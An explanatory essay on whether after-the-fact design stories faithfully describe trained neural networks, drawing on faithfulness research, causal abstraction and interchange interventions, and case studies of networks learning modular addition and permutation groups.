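# Do after-the-fact design stories faithfully explain how a trained neural network works?

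## What a design narrative about a trained network is

A neural network is a computer program whose behaviour depends on a large set of numbers called weights. An automatic procedure called training, rather than a programmer, sets the weights by making small corrections until the program scores well. Yet explanations of the finished network are often design narratives, which present a system as if someone had chosen its parts to serve a goal. For example, someone might explain that some parts find edges, others assemble the edges into faces, and the whole network exists to recognise people.

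For most artifacts, a design narrative records choices that someone made for a reason, such as the gear ratios of a bicycle. But *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025), a review of the field that studies the mechanisms inside trained networks, notes that developers of neural networks design only the training process and in almost all cases do not understand the network it produces. A design narrative about a trained network is therefore nearly always a post hoc explanation, written after training and with no role in making the network. The thesis *Explaining Deep Neural Networks* (2020) likewise classes methods as post hoc when they explain models that are already trained.

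An explanation written after a network is trained can still be correct, just as anatomists can explain hearts, which nobody designed. But it must be faithful, meaning that it matches what the network does internally and not only its outputs. In *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025) use the phrase "just-so stories" for explanations that happen to fit a network's behaviour on some inputs but may be wrong about how it works.

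### Weights, loss and data

Mathematically, a network is a function f(x; w). The input x might be the brightness values of a photograph, w stands for all the weights, and the output might be two probabilities, one for "cat" and one for "dog". The architecture fixes the form of f, usually as layers of simple units called neurons. In many image networks, each neuron multiplies the numbers from the layer before it by weights, adds up the products, and passes on the sum if it is positive and zero otherwise. InceptionV1, a classic image classifier, has around 10,000 neurons, according to *Circuits* (2020), a collection of Distill articles about the network's internals.

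Training also uses data D, a set of examples that each pair an input with the desired answer. The loss L, also called the objective, is a number that measures how far the network's outputs on D fall short of those answers. The training procedure computes L, works out which direction to change each weight to lower L, changes all the weights slightly in those directions, and repeats.

A network with a single weight is enough to show this. Let f(x; w) = w·x, let D hold one example, with input 2 and target 6, and let the loss be the squared error, L(w) = (2w − 6)². Start at w = 1, where the loss is 16. The slope of L there is 4(2w − 6) = −16, so raising w lowers the loss. With steps of 0.1 times the slope, the weight moves to 2.6 and the loss drops to 0.64. One more step gives w = 2.92 and a loss of about 0.03. After a few more steps the weight is practically 3, training stops, and the deployed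 program multiplies its input by 3.

That program contains no 6 and no squared error. Nobody could recover them from it, because a different example (input 5, target 15) or a different loss (absolute error) would also give the lowest loss at w = 3. The final system, meaning the trained network as it runs, consists of f and w. L and D are normally not among its parts, and deleting both changes no outputs. A large network can hold far more traces of its data than one number can, sometimes including whole passages of text, but it holds them as weights, not as a collection of examples.

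Most current language models are transformers, an architecture that cuts text into short pieces (tokens) and keeps a running list of numbers for each position in the text. Every layer adds something to these lists. Zhao (2026), in *From Approximation to Emergence*, writes a simplified layer as

r_next(t) = r(t) + Attn(r)_t + MLP(r(t)),

where r(t) is the list at position t. The attention term comes from several attention heads, components that fetch information from other positions. The MLP term comes from a small network of ordinary neurons that works on each position by itself.

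Heads and neurons are parts of the network that do computation. A feature is a quantity that the network's internal numbers represent, such as how strongly a patch of a picture resembles a floppy ear, and it may not match any single neuron. For example, *Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020) describes a neuron in InceptionV1 that responds to cat faces, the fronts of cars and cat legs. A circuit is a set of connected components that, according to some researcher, carries out one task. Ablation means removing a component, or blanking its output, to see what changes.

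### Search and design

In *Search versus design* (2020), Alex Flint discusses why the products of training should be hard to explain the way an engineer explains a design. He contrasts two ways of solving an engineering problem. In search, an engineer writes down an objective function and lets an optimisation process try many candidates and keep the one that scores best. In design, an engineer builds from materials they understand and periodically reorganises the result into pieces that can be described briefly. Flint calls the building "construction" and the reorganising "factorization". A programmer who uses the database software Postgres can think about rows and tables, and ignore where the bits sit in memory, because the people who built Postgres organised it to make that possible. Training involves only construction. Each step computes the loss and adjusts the weights, and making the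 weights understandable to a person does not in itself lower the loss.

Flint's worked example is a network that sorts lists of integers. The task is very well suited to training, because everybody agrees on what a sorted list is and a computer can generate unlimited examples. Even if the network passed every test, Flint would not use it where one wrong output would kill people, because the tests have a longest list and a largest integer, and nobody has seen how the network behaves beyond them. Few real systems have lives depending on every single output, but the tests are limited in the same way when the stakes are lower. To check the network, Flint would go through the operations and coefficients layer by layer, watch individual integers pass through, write fragments of pseudocode for larger and larger pieces, and finally judge whether the assembled pseudocode is a correct sorting algorithm.

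Pseudocode for how a network sorts lists would be a design narrative, and its value depends on how the investigator arrived at it. If they derived it from the network's weights, it can be used to predict what the network will do with a list longer than any in the tests, but if they wrote down a textbook sorting method because the outputs were sorted, it adds nothing to the test results.

Flint calls the kind of account that engineers want a "helpful story", which must be both simple and accurate. "Simple" means convenient for a human mind, not necessarily short. Most people can easily grasp a set of interlinked database tables, though it is complicated, while a ring in abstract algebra takes a few lines to define and baffles anyone without the background. "Accurate" means that a person can treat the artifact as though it were as simple as the story without being harmed or surprised. An artifact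 together with a helpful story is an abstraction layer. If its parts are comprehensible in the same way, with only a limited amount of glue between them, Flint calls the whole a comprehensible artifact. A car meets this definition, but a tree still does not after centuries of botany.

Flint applies these terms to a network that tells pictures of cats from pictures of dogs. The sentence "put in a picture and get back a label with a probability" is enough to turn the network into an abstraction layer. The network is not a comprehensible artifact, because nobody knows how to divide it into crisp subsystems. By Flint's definition, the one-sentence story is accurate as long as the labels are good. But it contains no claim about the inside of the network, so it cannot be faithful or unfaithful.

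The record of all the arithmetic that led from x to f(x; w) is a complete account of a network's output, but people usually don't want everything in it. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *Evaluating Explanations*, call this record the "straightforward explanation". They say it is valid but not good, because it is neither concise nor illuminating. Any shorter account has to leave things out, and a design narrative also adds things that are not in the record.

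### What the story adds

Here is a design narrative for the cat-and-dog classifier, invented for the purpose:

> The network first picks out edges, builds ears and muzzles from them, and then weighs the ears against the muzzles. Its aim is to tell cats from dogs. It learned from thousands of cat photographs that pointed ears mean a cat. It handles left-facing and right-facing heads separately, so that it can recognise an animal whichever way it faces.

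Each sentence brings in a different kind of content.

| Content | In the story | Is it in the final system? |
|---|---|---|
| Parts and steps | Edges, then ears and muzzles, then a weighing | Yes, if the claim is true; inspecting f and w can settle it |
| Goal | Telling cats from dogs | The sorting behaviour is; the loss that favoured it is not |
| Source in the data | Cat photographs | No; only their effect on the weights |
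| Reasons for the choices | "So that it can recognise an animal whichever way it is turned" | The two separate routes may be; the "so that" is not |

Claims about parts and steps can be very well supported. InceptionV1 has neurons that respond to curves, and Olah and colleagues offer seven lines of evidence that these neurons are curve detectors. In one test, the researchers set all the weights of a curve detector by hand, following their own account of how it works, and it behaved much like the original. But claims about parts can also be convincing and wrong. Many researchers have held that convolutional networks, the older standard kind for images, rely mainly on texture, which for this classifier would mean fur and not ears. *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture* (Burgert, Stoll and colleagues, 2025) tested this by suppressing shape, texture and colour in the pictures,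 and found that such networks rely predominantly on local shape. This fits the claim that the classifier uses ears and muzzles, but it is not evidence that any part of the network weighs one against the other. The same experiments also found that models for satellite and aerial images relied more on texture and models for medical images more on colour, so the answer for one network does not carry over to another.

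The goal is harder to locate, because f and w contain only a rule that gives pictures of cats a high probability of "cat". In everyday use, talking about the network's aim is a short way of saying what its outputs are useful for, and this causes no trouble. But it can mislead. If the classifier is given a picture of a lorry, its two probabilities must still add up to one, so it classifies the lorry as a cat or a dog, possibly with high confidence. Someone who had pictured an agent trying to tell cats from dogs might have expected it to give no answer.

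The sentence about the cat photographs could be true without describing anything in the final system. *Explaining Deep Learning Representations by Tracing the Training Process* (2021) presents a method that gives explanations of this form: the model predicts "frog" because training examples of frogs had the highest influence on what layer 14 computed. The researchers archive every update to the weights during training, and a person who has only f and w has no such archive to check the explanation against. Prototype networks, which Flint mentions, are an exception. They compare regions of the input picture with regions of training pictures, so some of the training data stays in the system.

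The arrangement that a design story gives reasons for may well exist. In InceptionV1, Olah and colleagues found mirrored pathways for dog heads facing left and dog heads facing right, which inhibit each other and then feed neurons that respond to both. But nobody compared this layout with another and preferred it. The closest literal claim is that such weights lowered the loss during training, and that needs its own evidence. In *Don't Just "Fix it in Post"*, Biderman, Khan and colleagues (2026) describe a case where the obvious reason for a structure would have been false. Some neurons respond only to one class of picture, and researchers thought they were promising, meaningful parts of the network. Later experiments showed that these neurons harmed performance, and further work identified them as leftovers from an early phase of training.

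Published explanations mix the four contents as freely as the invented one does. *Zoom In*, by Olah and colleagues, introduces the dog-head circuit by combining the goal and the data. It says that a model for ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, has to tell animals apart, including a hundred kinds of dog, and so unsurprisingly develops many neurons for dogs. Elsewhere, Olah and colleagues describe a neuron that detects cars, whose signal the next layer spreads over neurons that mostly respond to dogs. They believe the model does this to save neurons for more important tasks, but their evidence for the circuits does not support that explanation. Setting weights by hand can show how curve detection works, but the result would be the same whatever the reason for spreading the car signal. Testing the remark about dogs would require training the same architecture on a collection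 with few dogs and counting the dog neurons.

A network's history is still worth studying. Biderman and colleagues think that a science of AI should ask why a model developed a behaviour, and should treat the finished network as a snapshot of a longer process. *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (2026) also separates the two inquiries. It says that research on mechanisms has mostly described what trained networks have learned, and that how and why the mechanisms form remains an open question. An addition to the description of a network is therefore not necessarily a mistake just because it lies outside f and w. Some additions are harmless shorthand, while others lead people to expect things that the network will not do. "Its aim is to tell cats from dogs" is harmless for someone sorting pet photographs but misleads someone whose pictures include lorries.

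## What makes an explanation faithful

To tell harmless additions from misleading ones, we need a standard for when an explanation describes a network correctly. Researchers have used at least three: whether the explanation convinces people, whether it gives the same outputs as the network, and whether it matches the causes inside the network.

### Convincing people and matching outputs

Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, call an explanation plausible if it convinces people, and criticize many papers on natural language processing for confusing plausibility with faithfulness. In their example, a judge sees a model's prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with an explanation that the judge takes to be the model's reasoning. If the explanation is convincing but unfaithful, the judge may act on a reason that played no part in the prediction.

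An unfaithful explanation can be useful. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random content words when the model's answer is correct and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users would trust the answers with more plausible highlights and make better decisions, even though the highlights have nothing to do with how the model reached its answers.

Jacovi and Goldberg conclude that a test of an explanation's faithfulness should not use people's opinions of it, because anyone who could recognise the model's reasoning by reading about it would not need the explanation. People can still judge an explanation by experimenting on the network. Jacovi and Goldberg also rule out comparison with the correct answers to the task, because a faithful explanation has to cover the model's mistakes too, and people who use correct answers as the standard are tempted to describe what the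 model ought to do. Design narratives are especially prone to this error because they start from what the network is good for. *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* (2020) treats plausibility as an incentive of the explainer rather than a property of the explanation, and concludes that pursuing it in AI is an ethical issue.

Comparing outputs is stricter. If the explanation can itself make decisions, as a list of rules can, researchers measure how often its decisions match the model's and call the result fidelity. If it can't, they can ask people to guess the model's output from the input and the explanation. Any disagreement counts against the explanation, but full agreement proves it right only under the assumption that two models make the same predictions if and only if they use the same reasoning. Jacovi and Goldberg find that many published tests rely on this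 assumption, but an example with two neurons is enough to show that it is false.

### One small network, two stories

Let the inputs a and b be bits, each 0 or 1, and let the network compute

h1 = max(0, a + b − 1)

h2 = max(0, 1 − a − b)

output = h1 + h2.

The output is 1 when a and b are equal and 0 when they differ. In story A, h1 detects that both bits are on, h2 detects that both are off, and the output adds the two signals. In story B, h1 detects that only a is on, h2 detects that only b is on, and the output is 1 when neither detects anything. An engineer could sensibly build either one to compare two bits.

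| Input (a, b) | h1 | h2 | Output | "a without b" | "b without a" | Output in story B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| (0, 1) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| (1, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| (1, 1) | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

Both stories give the right output on all four possible pairs of bits. If an engineer built a second network that worked as story B describes, the two networks would make the same predictions through different computations.

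The values of h1 already count against story B, since h1 is 0 on (1, 0), where a detector of a without b should be active. But values can also seem to support a story that is wrong. Suppose the network had a third neuron, h3 = max(0, a − b), and the output ignored it. It would be 1 exactly when a is on without b, so someone who looked only at values would find one of story B's detectors, even though the network doesn't use it. *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* (Geiger, Lu and colleagues, 2021) constructs a similar case to show a limit of probes, which are small models that researchers train to read information out of a network's internal numbers. The probe succeeds even though the information it finds plays no causal role.

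### Swapping values between runs

Geiger and colleagues test for causes by changing a value inside the network and seeing what happens to the output. They explain the method with a network that adds three numbers x, y and z, each from 0 to 9.

1. Write the explanation as a small program with named intermediate values (a "causal model"). Here the program first computes S = x + y and then adds z.
2. Choose a place in the network where S might be, such as a group of neurons in one layer. This pairing of values with places is an alignment, and researchers usually have to try many.
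3. Run the network on a source input, say (4, 5, 6), and record the numbers at that place.
4. Run the network on a base input, say (1, 2, 3), but overwrite the numbers at that place with the recorded ones and let the later layers finish.
5. Make the same swap in the program. S is now 4 + 5 instead of 1 + 2, so the program outputs 9 + 3 = 12. Compare this with the network's output.

This procedure is called an interchange intervention. *Inducing Causal Structure for Interpretable Neural Networks* (2021) defines its result as the model's output for the base input with the chosen variables set to the values they would take on the source input. The test is demanding because 12 is neither the base input's sum, 6, nor the source input's, 15. A network that adds correctly but stores something other than x + y there will usually give a different number.

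If the network and the program agree for every pair of inputs, whichever intermediate value is swapped, then the program is a causal abstraction of the network. According to *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* (2023), this guarantees that the program's rule for each value faithfully describes what the matching part of the network does. Even the adding network has a thousand inputs, so testing S alone takes a million ordered pairs. With larger networks, researchers can only test a sample.

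In *Causal Abstraction*, Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues (2023) extend the idea into a general theory of when a simple algorithm is a faithful interpretation of a network, so that the field can avoid "just-so" stories. They are optimistic because researchers can measure and change every number in a network exactly, which nobody can do with a brain, the weather or an economy.

The same method distinguishes the two stories about the bits. If we copy the value of h1 from a run on (1, 1), where it is 1, into a run on (0, 1), the other neuron, h2, stays at 0, and the output changes from 0 to 1. Story A predicts this change, because h1 now means "both on". In story B, h1 means "a without b", which is false for (1, 1), and h2 means "b without a", which is true for (0, 1). Story B therefore wrongly predicts that the output stays at 0.

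Story B still makes a wrong prediction if its labels are swapped. With h1 meaning "b without a" and h2 meaning "a without b", the story does predict the 1. But when h1's value from (1, 0) is put into (0, 1), both neurons are 0, so the network's output stays at 0. The relabelled story predicts 1, because neither label is true of the input that its neuron's value came from.

In real networks, a failed swap may only mean that the researcher looked in the wrong place, because a feature can be spread over many neurons. That can't explain the failure here, since both neurons are 0 on both (0, 1) and (1, 0). Nothing computed from them could make the distinction between these inputs that story B requires.

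### Degrees of faithfulness

Few explanations of large networks pass every swap, and Jacovi and Goldberg doubt that strictly faithful ones will ever be found. An explanation simplifies, so it will differ from the model on some inputs, and a critic can always look for those inputs. Jacovi and Goldberg instead ask for a graded measure, so that people can call an explanation faithful enough for a given task or range of inputs. *Combining Causal Models for More Accurate Abstractions of Neural Networks* (2025) uses interchange intervention accuracy, the proportion of swaps in which the network and the explanation give the same output.

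For h1, four base inputs and four source inputs make sixteen possible swaps. Story A agrees with the network in all sixteen and story B in nine. The network outputs 0 in nine of the swaps, so always guessing 0 would score as well as story B, and story B's score doesn't show that it is about half true. An accuracy score means little unless it is compared with what a worthless explanation would score.

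A careless version of story A, in which the output is 1 if either neuron is active rather than the sum of the two, scores fifteen. The versions differ only when the value of h1 from a run on (1, 1) replaces its value in a run on (0, 0). Both neurons are then active and the network outputs 2, which it never does on an ordinary pair of bits.

Geiger and colleagues also used swaps on networks that they had not designed as demonstrations. The networks had to decide how two sentences are related, for example that "every baker eats no bread" contradicts "no angry baker eats no bread". A known algorithm had labelled all the examples by working out how matching words and phrases were related and combining the results up a tree. A transformer (a version of BERT) and an older kind of network, an LSTM, both learned the training examples almost perfectly, but BERT got 88% of the hardest test examples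 right and the LSTM got 46%.

One natural explanation of BERT's success would have been that it had learned the labelling algorithm. To test this, Geiger and colleagues expressed the hypothesis as programs, searched the networks for places that might hold the intermediate results, and swapped the values there. BERT partly matched the algorithm's causal structure, and the LSTM did not. The BERT result supports some of the algorithm's intermediate steps but not the whole tree.

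Swaps are one of several measures of faithfulness, and the others can give conflicting results. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), a thesis, still describes evaluating faithfulness as an open problem, because researchers use different proxies with different assumptions and reach conclusions that vary across tasks and models.

### Additions that predict nothing and additions that predict falsely

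Story A says that h1 detects that both bits are on, h2 detects that both are off, and the output adds the two. We could add that the network does this *in order to minimise the loss*. The longer story makes the same predictions as the shorter one for all sixteen swaps of h1, all sixteen swaps of h2, and the removal of a neuron, so the extra words add nothing to the description of the final system.

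A design story's claim about the past may still be true, but successful swaps are not evidence for it, because they would give the same results if someone had written the weights by hand without any training.

Other additions do change what people should expect. Suppose someone adds that the network is there to check whether two numbers are equal. This fits all four pairs of bits, but not numbers in general. If a and b are both 0.5, both neurons and the output are 0, although the numbers are equal. If a is 0 and b is 2, the output is 1, although they differ. The formulas simplify to |a + b − 1|, the distance between the sum and 1, which indicates equality only when the inputs are bits.

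A useful check on any added phrase is whether someone who believes it would make different predictions about the network than someone who has never heard it. If their predictions would be the same, the phrase can be removed without losing any of the description. If they would differ, an experiment can settle whether the phrase is right.

### Whether networks contain explanations

*A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* bases a general account on the difference between outputs and internal causes. Ayonrinde and Jaburi call an explanation behaviourally faithful if it produces the same outputs as the model. They call it explanatorily faithful over a range of inputs to the extent that its intermediate values at each layer closely match the model's. Story B is behaviourally faithful but not explanatorily faithful.

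Matching values alone is too weak a condition, as the idle neuron h3 shows. Ayonrinde and Jaburi also require the causal structure to match at each stage, and they adopt three conditions for saying that internal values represent a property. The values must carry information about the property, the model must use that information, and it must be possible to make the model misrepresent an input by patching in values from another one. For "both on", h1 meets all three conditions. Removing it makes the output on (1, 1) wrong, and patching its value from (1, 1) into the run on (0, 1) makes the network treat the bits as equal. h3 carries information about "a without b" but fails the other two conditions.

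They then define mechanistic interpretability as the search for explanations that are model-level, ontic, causal-mechanistic and falsifiable:

- A model-level explanation concerns the network by itself. For a language model, that means the step from a text to probabilities for the next token, without the surrounding software that picks the token or calls other programs.
- An ontic explanation refers only to things that exist. "The aether pushed the bottle and the bottle pushed the pen off the desk" describes a chain of causes, but there is no aether.
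- A causal-mechanistic explanation goes from cause to effect without gaps. "The cube is heavy because it is made of tungsten atoms" names real things but gives no steps. Ayonrinde and Jaburi also exclude explanations by correlation, by general law and by purpose. They call the last of these telic, and their example is that the heart exists to pump blood.
- They do not discuss "falsifiable" separately, but it ordinarily means that some possible observation would show the explanation to be wrong.

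By this definition, "in order to minimise the loss" is a telic (purpose-stating) phrase attached to a mechanistic explanation, so evidence for the mechanism is not evidence for the phrase. The phrase may still have value, and Ayonrinde and Jaburi say they do not use "mechanistic" as a term of praise.

Ayonrinde and Jaburi's account rests on a premise that is easier to dispute, that a network which does well on new data already contains an explanation of its behaviour (the "ur-explanation"), which researchers extract. They adapt an argument from the philosophy of science that the success of physics would be a miracle if its theories were far from the truth. Neural networks also predict new cases very well, they argue, so the networks' internal values probably correspond to real features of the world. They then apply the same argument to the researcher's explanation. If it correctly predicts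 the values at each layer and the effects of interventions, its success would be a strange coincidence unless it were roughly right.

The second application is stronger because the results of swaps are much harder to predict by luck. Good performance can come from memorised answers or a collection of faulty rules of thumb, as Ayonrinde and Jaburi acknowledge, and a perfect score on four pairs of bits fits story B as well as it fits story A. But they also warn that the statistical tests used in practice may be far too weak to establish explanatory faithfulness, and there are proofs that quite different explanations can pass such tests on the same network.

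Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*, reject the idea of a single correct way to divide a network into parts. Biologists study ecosystems, organs and molecules without treating one level as the real one, and Williams and colleagues think researchers should judge a division of a network by how well it supports understanding, prediction and intervention for the purpose at hand. Ayonrinde and Jaburi partly agree, accepting that the best explanation depends on what people want to do with it and which concepts they already have, but they maintain that the ur-explanation is unique.

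The two-bit network supports a weaker premise than theirs. Story A is correct, but so is a third story, in which h1 measures how far the sum exceeds 1, h2 measures how far it falls short, and the output adds the two. On bits, this story agrees with story A in every swap, and it still works on other numbers. As long as the inputs are bits, people can think in terms of detectors or distances, because nothing in the network makes one more correct than the other. Story B, however, is inconsistent with the network. Researchers can therefore discover that an explanation is false without assuming that exactly one explanation is true.

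### Explanations that are partly false

Requiring explanations to be ontic excludes idealisations, which describe things as simpler than they are. Idealisations are common in science, and some philosophers think they give understanding because they are simplified. Chirimuuta's draft paper *Prediction versus Understanding in Computationally Enhanced Neuroscience* (2018) defends this view with examples from brain research.

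For nearly three decades, researchers decoded intended arm movements from the motor cortex with a simple rule. The rule was based on the assumptions that a neuron's firing rate follows a cosine curve as the direction of movement changes and that the neurons' preferred directions are spread evenly. Researchers now believe both assumptions are false. Neural networks trained on the recordings decode movements better, but their builders cannot say what function the networks compute. Similarly, simple formulas for vision worked for dots and bars of light but failed for photographs, which trained networks handle well. Chirimuuta argues that the simple formulas still give more understanding than the networks do, because a scientist can see roughly what follows from them without doing the exact calculation.

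Chirimuuta considers three objections by the philosopher Kareem Khalifa, who ties understanding to truth. First, Khalifa argues that a simple formula may be approximately true. Chirimuuta answers that any curve can be approximated with a straight line, so the claim means nothing without an agreed margin of error, and neuroscientists did not find the old formulas accurate enough. Second, he argues that a false model may contain some truth, and that this part provides the whole explanation. She answers that scientists partly create that truth themselves. They average a neuron's activity over repeated trials, and the smooth pattern that the formula describes exists only in the average. Third, he suggests that accepting a false explanation because it is useful could itself count as a kind of knowledge. Chirimuuta agrees, since this gives up the idea that scientific knowledge consists only of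 true beliefs.

Her demand for a margin of error is easier to meet with trained networks than with brains, because researchers can run a network as often as they like and measure exactly how far an explanation is off. Her point about averages applies only in part, because a fixed network computes the same internal values every time it receives the same input, which leaves no variation between trials to average out. But researchers do average over different inputs. A neuron's mean activity over a thousand pictures of dogs may be a value it never takes on any single picture, so an explanation built on such means can describe a typical run that never happens.

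An idealisation is useful, then, when people know roughly where it fails and don't ask about those cases. The careless version of story A, which says "either" instead of "adds", is wrong about the output when both neurons are active. That never happens when the network runs on bits, so the simplification is harmless for people who only run it that way. Somebody who plans to edit the neurons' values needs the exact version. Similarly, the old formulas for vision were good enough for bars of light but became misleading when people relied on them for photographs.

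Story B is useful only to someone who cares about the outputs alone. Suppose an engineer wants the network to output 1 on (1, 0) as well. Following story B, they would remove h1, the supposed detector of a without b. But the output on (1, 0) would stay at 0, and the output on (1, 1), which had been correct, would drop to 0.

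## When several algorithms fit the same network

Claims about parts and steps were easy to check in the two-bit network, which has four possible inputs and formulas short enough to read, but they are harder to check in trained networks. Researchers have tested them most closely on small networks that learn arithmetic, because they understand the task completely and can run the networks on every possible input. Even there, different groups have studied the same kind of network and described different algorithms.

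### Adding by rotation

Modular addition wraps around like the hours on a clock, so that 10 + 3 = 1 when the modulus is 12. Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, trained a one-layer transformer with four attention heads and 512 neurons to add with modulus 113. They trained it on 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs of numbers. The network soon answered those pairs correctly while still failing on the rest. After about 10,000 passes through the data, it got nearly all the others right, a kind of delayed learning called grokking.

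Nanda and colleagues concluded from the weights that the finished network adds by rotating around a circle:

1. Choose a frequency k and let w = 2πk/113. Place each number a on a circle at the angle wa, by storing cos(wa) and sin(wa).
2. Combine the two inputs with the school identities cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa)cos(wb) − sin(wa)sin(wb) and sin(w(a + b)) = sin(wa)cos(wb) + cos(wa)sin(wb).
3. Give each candidate answer c the score cos(w(a + b − c)), which is highest when c is the correct sum.
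4. Do this for five frequencies and add up the scores. With one frequency, some wrong answers score almost as high as the right one, but the five waves only peak together at the right one.

The five frequencies in the main network were 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. An engineer could have used others.

Part of the evidence comes from reading the weights. The weights that map neurons to scores depend almost entirely on ten directions, a sine and a cosine for each of five frequencies, and the remainder is less than 0.55% of the weights' total size. Along these directions, the neurons' values closely follow cos(w(a + b)) and sin(w(a + b)), which explain 93 to 98% of the variance. Of the 512 neurons, 433 mostly follow a single frequency.

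Nanda and colleagues also changed the network to test whether it needed the parts they had described. Removing any of the five frequencies from the scores raised the loss significantly, while removing everything except the five lowered it by 70%. Restricting the neurons to the terms in the explanation lowered the loss by 77%. The network did slightly better with only the parts in the explanation, which suggests that most of the rest is noise. But removing frequencies would also damage a network that used the same circles in some other way.

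### The clock and the pizza

In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) found such a network. They call Nanda's algorithm the clock. They call the other one the pizza because it uses the inside of the circle instead of the edge.

Both algorithms are easiest to follow on a 12-hour dial, where each hour is 30 degrees. To compute 3 + 5, the clock algorithm adds the angles, 90 and 150 degrees, and gets 240 degrees, which is 8 o'clock. The pizza algorithm takes the point halfway between 3 and 5. On a dial of radius 1, this midpoint is 0.87 from the centre, at an angle of 120 degrees. Doubling the angle gives 240 degrees, the same answer. Doubling also works for pairs on the other side of the dial. The midpoint of 9 and 11 is at 300 degrees, and doubling that gives 600, which is 240 after subtracting a full turn of 360.

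The two methods differ when the inputs are far apart. The midpoint of 1 and 7 is the centre of the dial, and so is the midpoint of 2 and 8, so the pizza method cannot distinguish their sums, 8 and 10. Zhong and colleagues give the clock's score for a candidate c as cos(w(a + b − c)). The pizza's score is this multiplied by |cos(w(a − b)/2)|, the distance of the midpoint from the centre.

| Inputs that sum to 8 | Hours apart | Clock's score for 8 | Pizza's score for 8 |
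|---|---|---|---|
| 4 and 4 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 3 and 5 | 2 | 1 | 0.87 |
| 2 and 6 | 4 | 1 | 0.50 |
| 1 and 7 | 6 | 1 | 0 |

The clock and pizza algorithms require different operations. The clock has to multiply cos(wa) by cos(wb), which attention can do because it multiplies input-dependent quantities together. The pizza needs only averages and absolute values, and two ReLU neurons can compute an absolute value, since |x| = max(0, x) + max(0, −x).

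Zhong and colleagues trained two one-layer transformers with modulus 59, a standard one and one with attention fixed to weight every position equally. Both arranged the numbers in circles. In the fixed-attention network, the score of the correct answer depended on the distance between the inputs, as the pizza story predicts. In the standard network, it did not. When the researchers removed all but one circle, the fixed-attention network's accuracy fell to 32.8%, and it failed completely at particular distances. With three circles, its accuracy reached 91.4%, because inputs that are opposite on one circle need not be opposite on another. The standard network reached 100% with three circles.

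For a single circle, the pizza formula explained about 99% of the variance in the fixed-attention network's scores, and the clock formula explained about 75%. That 75% is weak evidence for the clock because the two formulas overlap heavily. The midpoint's distance from the centre averages 2/π and the square of that distance averages 1/2, so the clock formula would explain (2/π)² ÷ 1/2, or about 81%, of the variance even if a network followed the pizza formula exactly. The same calculation supports the clock story for the network of Nanda and colleagues, who found 93 to 98% on their measure, where a network that followed the pizza formula exactly would have scored about 81%.

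Zhong and colleagues also trained networks with attention partway between fixed and free. As they allowed more attention, the networks switched from pizzas to clocks, and wider networks needed more attention to switch. Some seemed to be hybrids that used the clock algorithm on some circles and the pizza algorithm on others. Many networks with perfect accuracy had no circles. Only 34% of the one-layer transformers had them, and between 6 and 12% of those with two to four layers. All the networks had the same task and objective, so knowing these would not have told anyone which algorithm a network used.

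The pizza networks also show how a reason why part of a network formed can end up in a description of what that part does. Besides its three main circles, the network with fixed attention had three fainter ones, on which pairs that are nearly opposite on a main circle lie close together. Zhong and colleagues write that networks find "a clever way to compensate" for the pizza algorithm's weakness. But they report that the fainter circles play no significant role in the final predictions and reach only 16.7% accuracy by themselves. They conjecture that these circles formed early in training, when they did make up for the weakness, and that later training pruned them. If so, compensation explains why the circles are there but poorly describes what they do now.

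### Three accounts of one task

Modular addition is a simple example of a group, a set of elements with a rule for combining any two of them into a third. A harder example is the group S5, the 120 ways of rearranging five cards. Doing two rearrangements in a row is the same as doing a single one, which the network has to output. Unlike in addition, the order of the two inputs matters.

*A Toy Model of Universality* (Chughtai, Chan and Nanda, February 2023) generalised the clock to all such groups. Any shuffle of five cards can be written as a matrix, a grid of zeros and ones in which each one marks a card's old and new positions. Multiplying two of these matrices gives the matrix for the combined shuffle. A candidate answer is scored by multiplying the result by the matrix that undoes the candidate, then adding up the numbers on the diagonal. The total is the number of cards that the candidate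 puts in the right place, which is five only for the correct answer. According to Chughtai and colleagues, the networks use more compact matrices that do the same job. The circles of modular addition are the special case in which every matrix is a rotation.

The researchers reported evidence like that for the clock. Two families of matrices explained 84.8% of the variance in the scores, and using only that part of the scores reduced the loss on test data by 70%. The network's tables for its inputs could have varied in 120 independent ways but varied in only 17, exactly the number the two families require. The researchers found the same general algorithm in other networks, but with different matrices, so they concluded that studying one network would not reveal the details of another.

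Stander, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets*, repeated this set-up for S5 but found no evidence that the neurons multiply matrices, except in the trivial case where the matrix is the single number +1 or −1. Instead, nearly every neuron's inputs took only a few distinct values, and shuffles with something in common shared a value. Mathematicians call such a set of shuffles a coset.

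A typical neuron in their account checks one fact, for example whether the card that starts in place 1 ends up in place 5. The first shuffle moves that card to some place i. The second shuffle moves the card in some place j to place 5, so the card from place 1 ends up there exactly when i = j. The network gives the five places the values 4, 2, 0, −2 and −4, and the neuron receives the value for i minus the value for j. A difference of zero means that i = j, and any other difference means that the card has gone elsewhere. A neuron passes on only positive sums, so a second neuron with the signs reversed is needed to detect negative differences. Whenever either neuron is active, the network lowers the scores of all the shuffles that put the card in place 5. Twenty-five such checks, one for each pair of starting and final places, are enough to identify any shuffle.

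This algorithm also gives high scores to candidates that put many cards in the right places, so its scores resemble those of matrix multiplication. Stander and colleagues proved that the two sets of scores are correlated. They argue that most of the evidence for matrix multiplication fits their account equally well, and say they could not reproduce the rest.

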